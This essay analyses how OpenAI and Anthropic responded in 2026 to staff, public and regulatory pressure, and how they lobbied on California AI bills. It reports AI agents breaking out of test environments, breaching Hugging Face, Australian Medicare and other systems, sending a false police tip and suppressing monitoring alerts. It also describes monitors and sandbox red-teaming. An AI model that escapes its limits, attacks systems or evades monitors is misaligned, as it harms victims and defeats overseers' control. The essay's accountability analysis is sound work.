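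Researchers and other employees do claim one larger success, telling Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. A company spokesperson instead attributed OpenAI's policy positions to what it sees in its own technology. Public opinion was also turning against the industry, which gave executives another reason to adapt.

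By late November the disagreement had moved to unreleased models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some researchers believed that all training of new models should stop, while others were confident that people could always keep control. Shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading that month, Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure." He left the company to judge when a system is safe, so staff who think it has already moved too fast have no agreed way to show that he has broken his word.

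Employees could gain more leverage by organizing across companies. In 2026, hundreds of employees at rivals Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI. They feared that the government would play the companies off against each other, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees could also coordinate strikes. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a model that was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike over the same design. Unions face less antitrust scrutiny than companies when they negotiate with each other, so staff might reach an agreement that their employers couldn't. That reading of the law may be optimistic when staff want to limit what companies build rather than improve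 working conditions. Employees who strike over something unrelated to their work also lose their legal protection against dismissal, and would have to rely on being too valuable to fire.

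## The public: what companies did after incidents became known

Members of the public lack the leverage of researchers, who can refuse to finish a model or threaten to join a rival. From 2023 to 2025 the public pressed developers mostly by signing open letters, which had little visible effect. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic soon stopped some of their training. A specific failure seems to move companies more than a general appeal, though a company that has just lost control of its software also has its own reasons to stop.

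### General appeals in 2023 and 2025

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a survey that spring by the research group Rethink Priorities, 51 percent of American adults supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. No leading developer announced one. Altman challenged the letter, in Oliver's terms, by saying it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the signatories wanted for a while, though not because of the letter.

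In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter, published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never exist, while 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. Developers mostly ignored the statement. Two weeks later Microsoft announced a superintelligence team and promised to keep the technology under human control.

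Polls like these can overstate the pressure on a company. Someone who favors a ban may still pay for ChatGPT, and a campaigning organization chose the questions in the 2025 poll. But later polling pointed the same way. In October 2026 CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The questions differ too much to show whether opinion had shifted since 2025. By then, however, officials had specific incidents to investigate and could demand documents about them.

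### The breach and the pauses

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The direct damage seems to have been limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days and the only customer content they reached was five datasets. People were alarmed mainly because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack.

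OpenAI restricted its own research immediately afterward. According to its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared, and OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on August 28.

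The post gave a second reason for these steps. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own accounts. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission in its report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

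On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. A month later it said it had halted cyber evaluations run with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its head of safeguards also described a huge review of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. A rival's scandal seems to have led Anthropic to search its own records, as Oliver would expect in a field whose members watch one another closely.

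OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

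Unlike the pauses, the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra required OpenAI to give up a planned release, and presumably the revenue from it. A company that only wanted to calm its critics could have found a less expensive way to do so. But releasing a model with that test result two months after the Hugging Face incident would have been an enormous commercial risk, so OpenAI might have shelved it even if it cared only about profit.

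### Telling the Australian government

On June 18, 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach. The company emailed the Australian government about it on September 10, using a publicly listed address. The prime minister revealed the breach in late September, and on October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

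The case is a good test of disclosure because the victim hadn't noticed anything. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If OpenAI had wanted to conceal the incident for good, it could have said nothing. The delay still matters, since the company knew for between ten and forty days before disclosing the breach. In August it published a long post about its new safeguards, but Australian officials who read it would not have known that it concerned them.

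Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the people affected. He also said, in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so contacted their technical counterparts. Both explanations are plausible and resemble the unplanned decoupling that Crilly and colleagues found in multinationals, but an embarrassed company would also have reason to offer them. Dated internal messages about whether to tell Australia would be much better evidence of the company's reasons than testimony given after the story broke.

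OpenAI did change its practice. Around the end of September, it found a breach affecting the state of New South Wales and notified the state within 48 hours. Kwon credited live monitoring of tests and a new rule to notify people even before the company fully understands what happened. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that exposure changed a developer's conduct, because the company, the country and the kind of incident were the same, and the main difference was that the first delay had become a scandal. It's only one case, though, and OpenAI knew it was under close scrutiny in Australia.

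The table compares the dates of several events with the dates when the public learned of them.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organizations | From April | July 30 |
| An OpenAI model accessed Medicare statistics | June 18 | Late September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) |
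| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | By mid-August | August 18 |
| OpenAI began its September pause | About September 20 | September 25 |
| OpenAI resumed training | October 1 | October 23 |

OpenAI admitted its role fastest in the case where the victim had already gone to the police and the press. When nobody outside the company knew of an incident, days or months passed before outsiders learned of it.

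### The inquiries

In August, attorneys general from 15 states joined a coalition demanding information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, senators from both parties sent the company separate questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Republican Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the agents' behavior, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

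Hawley then chaired a hearing on September 30, where he argued that AI developers should pay for harm from faulty products as other manufacturers do. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. The hearing closed without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Congress may press harder in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will control subpoena power from January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

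The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the Senate. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials makes sense, because a consumer agency can punish a false promise of safety more easily than an unsafe experiment.

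Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its share sale to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic needs investors' money, and an inquiry gives them a reason to worry before they buy.

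California acted most forcefully. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the company replied that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

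Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 cases came from the company's own reports and aren't 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, OpenAI told the state about many incidents that it hadn't disclosed publicly. It may have had good reasons for withholding them, since some of the people affected may have wanted time to repair their systems.

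California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count differently, perhaps by the number of people misled, but OpenAI probably has more to fear from an order to change how it trains models or give up profits.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the leading labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the same statement, it promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general, so it challenged the lawsuit while claiming to cooperate with the inquiry.

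Days before California sued OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav that relays the American outlet MediaPost. The nonprofits want much the same thing as the signatories of 2023, but a judge can compel the companies to respond.

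### Three readings of the pauses

OpenAI may have stopped training because the public was angry, because its engineers needed time to fix a real danger, or because a short pause was the easiest way to quiet critics. Oliver would call the third pacifying, a form of compromise. Her typology doesn't cover the second, which is ordinary risk management, because a company that fixes a problem for its own reasons isn't responding to anyone's demand.

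| Reading | When a pause should begin | What it should cover | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence to the public | After outsiders learn of a failure | Whatever critics want stopped, including rapid progress in general | When critics are satisfied |
| Risk management | After the company finds a danger, whether or not outsiders know | The work that creates the danger | When tests show that the repairs hold |
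| Minimum step | Around the time of bad publicity | Work that the company can easily spare | As soon as attention allows |

The timing of the September pause fits risk management best. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started around September 20, the day the research model got out and five days before the public heard about either event. This counts against the conclusion readers could have drawn from the news on September 25, that embarrassment over the government websites had caused the pause. However, OpenAI may be counting from when it stopped the affected run, and may have halted its other models later. The company was also under investigation by then and could expect the incident to come out eventually.

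The pause in the summer is harder to interpret because the harm and the publicity came within days of each other. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks and carried on, then stopped once the breach was known. That seems to count against the risk management explanation, but a manager who never saw the warnings couldn't have acted on them, and a break-in is much stronger evidence of danger than a suspicious log. OpenAI's post also doesn't give the dates of the two-week pause, so outsiders can't tell whether it began before or after August 7, when the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

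The scope of both pauses is evidence against acquiescence to the public. Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, but OpenAI mainly restricted the dangerous work, in which a capable model could run code or reach the internet. The restrictions also seem to require too much computing power to be just a gesture. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, and Kwon told the Australian committee that alignment work now takes a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total. Both figures come from the company, and nobody outside it has audited them. A skeptic could add that OpenAI kept the customer-facing parts of its business running throughout.

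A safeguard that OpenAI published but didn't follow would support the skeptic. According to the August post, when the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. California alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is true, and the rule already applied to that run, OpenAI fell well short of its policy a month after publishing it. The cause could be anything from indifference to a reviewer who didn't see the alert.

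OpenAI resumed training on October 1, the day after Hawley held his hearing, the FTC confirmed its investigation and Bonta announced his subpoena. A company that had paused to satisfy the public would be unlikely to restart then. OpenAI told the public three weeks later, so for most of October many people presumably believed that the pause was still in force. The silence fits the minimum-step reading, because OpenAI kept looking cautious after it had resumed training, but the company may also have been busy and seen no duty to announce the restart.

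OpenAI's actions before restarting are better evidence for risk management. It set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and the company then fixed the flaws they had used. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. Bonta points out that early in October the company also reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

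Outside confirmation is limited. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

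Risk management is the best single explanation of why OpenAI stopped in September, and it probably explains much of the summer pause too. Public pressure better explains the faster notices to Australian governments and perhaps the decision to announce the pauses at all. The possibility that OpenAI did only the minimum is hardest to rule out for the length of the pauses, because OpenAI alone decided how much safety was enough and never published a measurable condition for restarting.

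Internal records could show whether the pause was risk management or the minimum step. Risk management would be more likely if OpenAI listed the repairs and a test for each at the start of the pause, then restarted only after every repair passed. A memo showing that OpenAI chose two weeks because a launch was due in the third would favor the minimum step. The training schedule from before the breach would also help, since a pause would have disrupted little if the computers were already due to be used for something else. California's lawsuit may reveal some of these records, because the two sides would normally have to exchange documents before a trial.

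## Lobbying: support for regulation or an attempt to control it?

OpenAI was advising lawmakers on what the rules should be while investigators were asking it what had gone wrong in its tests. Lobbying is the hardest conduct to classify because a company that helps write a rule could send lawmakers the same letter whether it is preparing to comply, bargaining over the terms or shaping the rule to suit itself.

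Suppose a bill lists twenty safety tests, and Larkfield asks the legislature to let each developer choose its own. The request is sensible because tests go out of date quickly, but it would also let Larkfield avoid the two tests its models fail. Oliver would call the request influence whatever the motive, so the label doesn't distinguish helping the legislature from trying to take over its decision. Comparing what a company asked for with what happened to the text of several bills can help tell the two apart, and California has debated enough bills since 2024 to do this.

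### SB 1047, the bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to make sure they could shut their models down, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes and send the attorney general a statement of compliance. The state could have sued companies that didn't comply (Digital Insurance, *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*). Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

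Anthropic offered its support on conditions in a letter of July 23, 2024, which it headed "Support If Amended" and which listed the changes it wanted. It asked the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Influence is a better label for this than bargaining, because Anthropic made only its political support conditional and didn't threaten to disobey the law.

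The legislature granted much of what Anthropic wanted. In August it removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state body that would have issued detailed guidance, and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On August 21 Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. One of his remaining worries was that another state agency could now set binding requirements for private auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

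OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the senator, Jason Kwon argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with chemical and biological weapons, and that states trying to build their own expertise would compete for the same scarce specialists. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

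Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks. He proposed no change to the safety duties themselves. The legislature could meet Anthropic's objections by amending the bill, but no state bill could have met OpenAI's. OpenAI's letter is consistent with either a sincere belief in federal regulation or an expectation that Congress would do nothing.

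Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Kwon's letter had made a different argument, so the stated reason for the veto is poor evidence that OpenAI persuaded him.

### SB 53 loses its audits

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which became California's frontier AI law. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the job, and the attorney general would have received the results. The final act does not include this requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's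 *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

It isn't clear who got the audits removed. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). A company may have asked the governor for the change, or his staff may have decided that few people were qualified to do the audits.

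Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Amodei told KQED that the "precise tests" in the previous year's bill would have become outdated, and that he liked that SB 53 distinguished large companies from small ones. He added that Anthropic wanted to avoid holding back competitors, or even being accused of it. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill, so Anthropic broke with much of its industry. But Anthropic had had a published safety framework since 2023, so a law requiring one added little to what it was already doing.

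OpenAI tried to change what would count as compliance. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom without naming SB 53. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), recommended that California treat frontier developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so under the proposal it would have satisfied California without doing anything more.

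Lehane's idea had decent reasons behind it. Federal testers can work with classified information, and filling in three versions of the same report makes a company no safer than filling in one. But he asked California to accept a company's signature on a document, which doesn't guarantee that the company will follow it. The state instead required each large developer to publish and follow its own framework.

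A year later, OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it "has supported". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Both statements can be true if the company came to support the law after it passed, but most readers would take the phrase to mean that OpenAI had helped it pass.

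### The auditing laws of 2026

California took up outside audits again with two linked bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 813 as first proposed in 2025 would have let approved private organizations certify developers and would have rewarded those certified with an affirmative defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. An affirmative defense can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's account of events is correct. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed that version as a possible alternative to "heavy-handed regulation".

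By the time Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, it offered developers less legal protection than the first version had. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a patient sues Larkfield because its medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. Under the first version, a certificate could have ended the case unless Larkfield had misbehaved on purpose, but under the final law the court weighs the audit along with everything else.

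Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes how AB 1405 and SB 813 fit together. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they audit an AI system for compliance with California law. They can't review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest would be likely to impair their judgment, and they must keep their records for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

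An auditor can't easily be independent of a company whose help it needs. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used belonged to the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR still published embarrassing findings, but a less established auditor might worry about losing access if it did the same.

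Trade associations opposed the scheme. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups had objected to AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was a "virtually non-existent" field without common standards or professional rules. SB 813 was meant to create those standards, but TechNet opposed it too, on the grounds that a California standard would add to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber doubted that the seven-member commission then proposed in the bill could know enough about every industry that uses AI, but said it would drop its opposition if lawmakers amended the bill.

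The second set of objections is consistent with the first, because a group can want standards and prefer that an international body write them. But lawmakers who follow such advice can wait a long time, since they hear one year that audits are premature without standards and the next year that the state shouldn't write any.

Safety campaigners, like companies, got the bill's text changed. Encode asked that the governor not appoint nearly all of the commission's members, and the bill's author agreed to let the legislature appoint two. Another amendment reserved a seat for a practicing accountant with experience checking AI systems. If asking for amendments counts as manipulation, safety campaigners also engage in it.

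### Why OpenAI and Anthropic get different readings

OpenAI announced its support for both bills on September 9, after the legislature had passed them and on the day Newsom signed them. By then its endorsement couldn't affect the text and probably made little difference to the outcome. The Assembly committee's analysis in July listed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a registered supporter.

Critics tend to receive Anthropic's support for outside checks more warmly than OpenAI's. Wiener called Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation when it backed SB 53. Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics had described OpenAI's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". But Nathan Calvin, a critic at Encode, was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI backed compulsory audits in Illinois (Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s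 political strategy*).

The two companies' records explain some of this difference, but both companies changed their positions. In March 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to eventually become a legal requirement, but thought it wasn't yet obvious what the law should demand. That August, it was uneasy about binding rules for auditors. By June 2026 Amodei wanted a qualified outsider to test every model above a certain size and the government to be able to block the release of any that failed. The Assembly committee also quotes an Anthropic framework that would let evaluators publicly disagree with a developer's claims about risk.

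OpenAI moved later and less smoothly. On July 15, 2026, Lehane (2026) warned against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and argued that states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews. Eight weeks later he endorsed a state scheme for approving the people who would do such reviews. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face breach in the meantime. The reversal was only partial, since in July he had already named independent audits as one of three things every state law should include.

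| Bill | How the text changed or what it requires | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Lost a proposed state body and some enforcement before harm | Moved from conditional support to cautious approval | Opposed it and asked for federal rules |
| SB 53, 2025 | Lost compulsory yearly audits | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept European or federal agreements as compliance |
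| SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Audits remained voluntary, and their protection in court became weaker | Was calling for compulsory outside testing | Endorsed them after the legislature had voted |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Requires a yearly outside audit | Supported it | Supported it |

The Illinois bill is better evidence of commitment than California's two auditing bills because it imposes a duty on large developers. Each year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a summary. Both companies backed this requirement, so their positions on the bill give no reason to trust one more than the other on audits.

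### Washington or the states

In OpenAI's statement of September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) went beyond California and called on Congress to impose mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. He proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and rules for reporting incidents, and he wanted them to apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that the call followed several incidents with OpenAI's agents and came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

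A federal law can leave states free to demand more, or it can override their laws, which is called pre-emption. If Congress required only a safety framework, developers would still have to meet Illinois's audit requirement unless the federal law pre-empted it.

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that together form a national standard in practice, and Congress then adopts it. Politico reports that OpenAI turned to the states because its push for friendly federal legislation was failing. A critic could conclude that the company wants to settle the content of state laws before a stricter state sets the pattern. Lehane wrote that making laws alike "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but a state that added a demanding rule of its own would presumably create the patchwork he warned about.

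But federal rules wouldn't necessarily be weaker. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year, while SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Lehane called congressional efforts, including theirs, a productive step, and in September OpenAI endorsed a measure that would require outside safety reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

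On September 29, OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing a federal vision that favored self-regulation over government oversight. Less than three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments". He had also promised to work on industry standards in the meantime, so signing wasn't a clear reversal, though it would become one if OpenAI cited the accord as a reason for Congress to wait.

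### Political money

Companies and their executives can also try to change who writes the law by funding super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC involved in AI policy, has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

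On June 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said that it neither directs the group nor can see into its operations. It asked people to judge its views by what it says and does in public.

The law distinguishes Brockman's donation from a corporate one, but that settles less than OpenAI suggests. Brockman helps run the company and presumably gains if it does well, so his money can serve its interests without anyone at OpenAI directing it. But treating every executive's donation as a corporate act would give OpenAI credit or blame for political views its staff hold privately. It makes more sense to record the donation as Brockman's and ask whether the group campaigns against rules that OpenAI claims to support. If it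 does, the company's public position is less informative, because legislators will notice both the position and the campaign. Brockman's decision to drop a further gift to a pro-AI group suggests that staff and the public can make such spending uncomfortable.

### Manipulation or legitimate participation

It is easy to argue that this lobbying was manipulation in Oliver's sense. Both companies tried to change demands before having to meet them, and each wanted rules close to its existing practice. The clearest example is Lehane's 2025 proposal, under which California would have kept its law but let developers comply by signing a document OpenAI had already promised to sign elsewhere. Legislators also depend on developers for technical advice, so a company can influence what they consider practical long before anyone writes a bill.

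The two California proposals would have given AI companies influence over regulation, but not control. If the state had accepted the European code, European officials, not OpenAI, would have gained the power to define good conduct. AI businesses would have held two of the seven seats on the commission in SB 813. The White House accord comes closer to control because the companies that signed it will meet to set their own standards.

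There is also a good case that most of this is legitimate participation. The companies signed their letters, and legislators could refuse their requests. California rejected Lehane's proposed shortcut, and it enacted the auditing laws over the objections of TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, another trade association. Developers also know things about their models that legislators need to know. Without that information, the state might require tests that no longer work or fail to require ones that do. Larkfield would not be acting more responsibly if it let a bad bill pass and then sued.

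I think Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are more fairly described as participation. The company named its objections and became more supportive after the legislature met many of them. OpenAI's 2025 letter was closer to an attempt to secure a convenient rule, although it was too open to count as deception.

### Tests that could tell them apart

A company that supports a rule costing it more than its rivals is probably sincere, because it has little to gain commercially. But a company that supports a rule costing it less than its rivals may still be sincere. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add a duty to monitor models during training and testing. It had just built such monitoring, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller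 competitors, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield already spends $50 million a year on monitoring and supports a law requiring it. The law would add nothing to Larkfield's expenses, but a rival with revenue of $600 million would have to spend about 8 percent of it to comply. Larkfield would therefore benefit from the law even if it had installed the monitoring purely to protect the public. Judging companies' motives by whether they benefit from a law will often count against careful companies, because they acted first.

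Kimura's argument also depends on who has to comply. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so extending them would not burden a startup unless the state lowered the revenue threshold. OpenAI would gain more of an advantage over medium-sized rivals, or over large ones that had spent less on safety.

Another test is whether a company's private requests match its public position. Evidence could come from draft amendments, calendars of meetings with officials and instructions to trade associations. If OpenAI praised audits in public while its paid lobbyist asked legislators to delay them, the lobbyist's request would be better evidence of what the company wanted. OpenAI's published letters allow only a partial check. They show that it has consistently preferred federal rules since 2024, but they fit poorly with its later claim that it supported SB 53.

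Another useful question is whether the company already does what it wants the law to require. On September 9, Lehane said that developers should have to give prompt written notice to any organization whose protected systems their models break into. The same day, The Business Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents had hijacked a German website and had kept quiet about it. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September 10. The company may have been bringing its conduct into line with its proposal, but it had not done so when it published it.

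On September 18, Newsom ordered California officials to consult experts and report by November 16 on several stronger measures, including placing evaluators inside frontier laboratories, having outsiders verify safety frameworks, and creating a government-verifiable "kill switch" for the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit evaluators voluntarily. If California tries to make that compulsory, the amendments they request will be better evidence of their position on regulation than their public support for audits.
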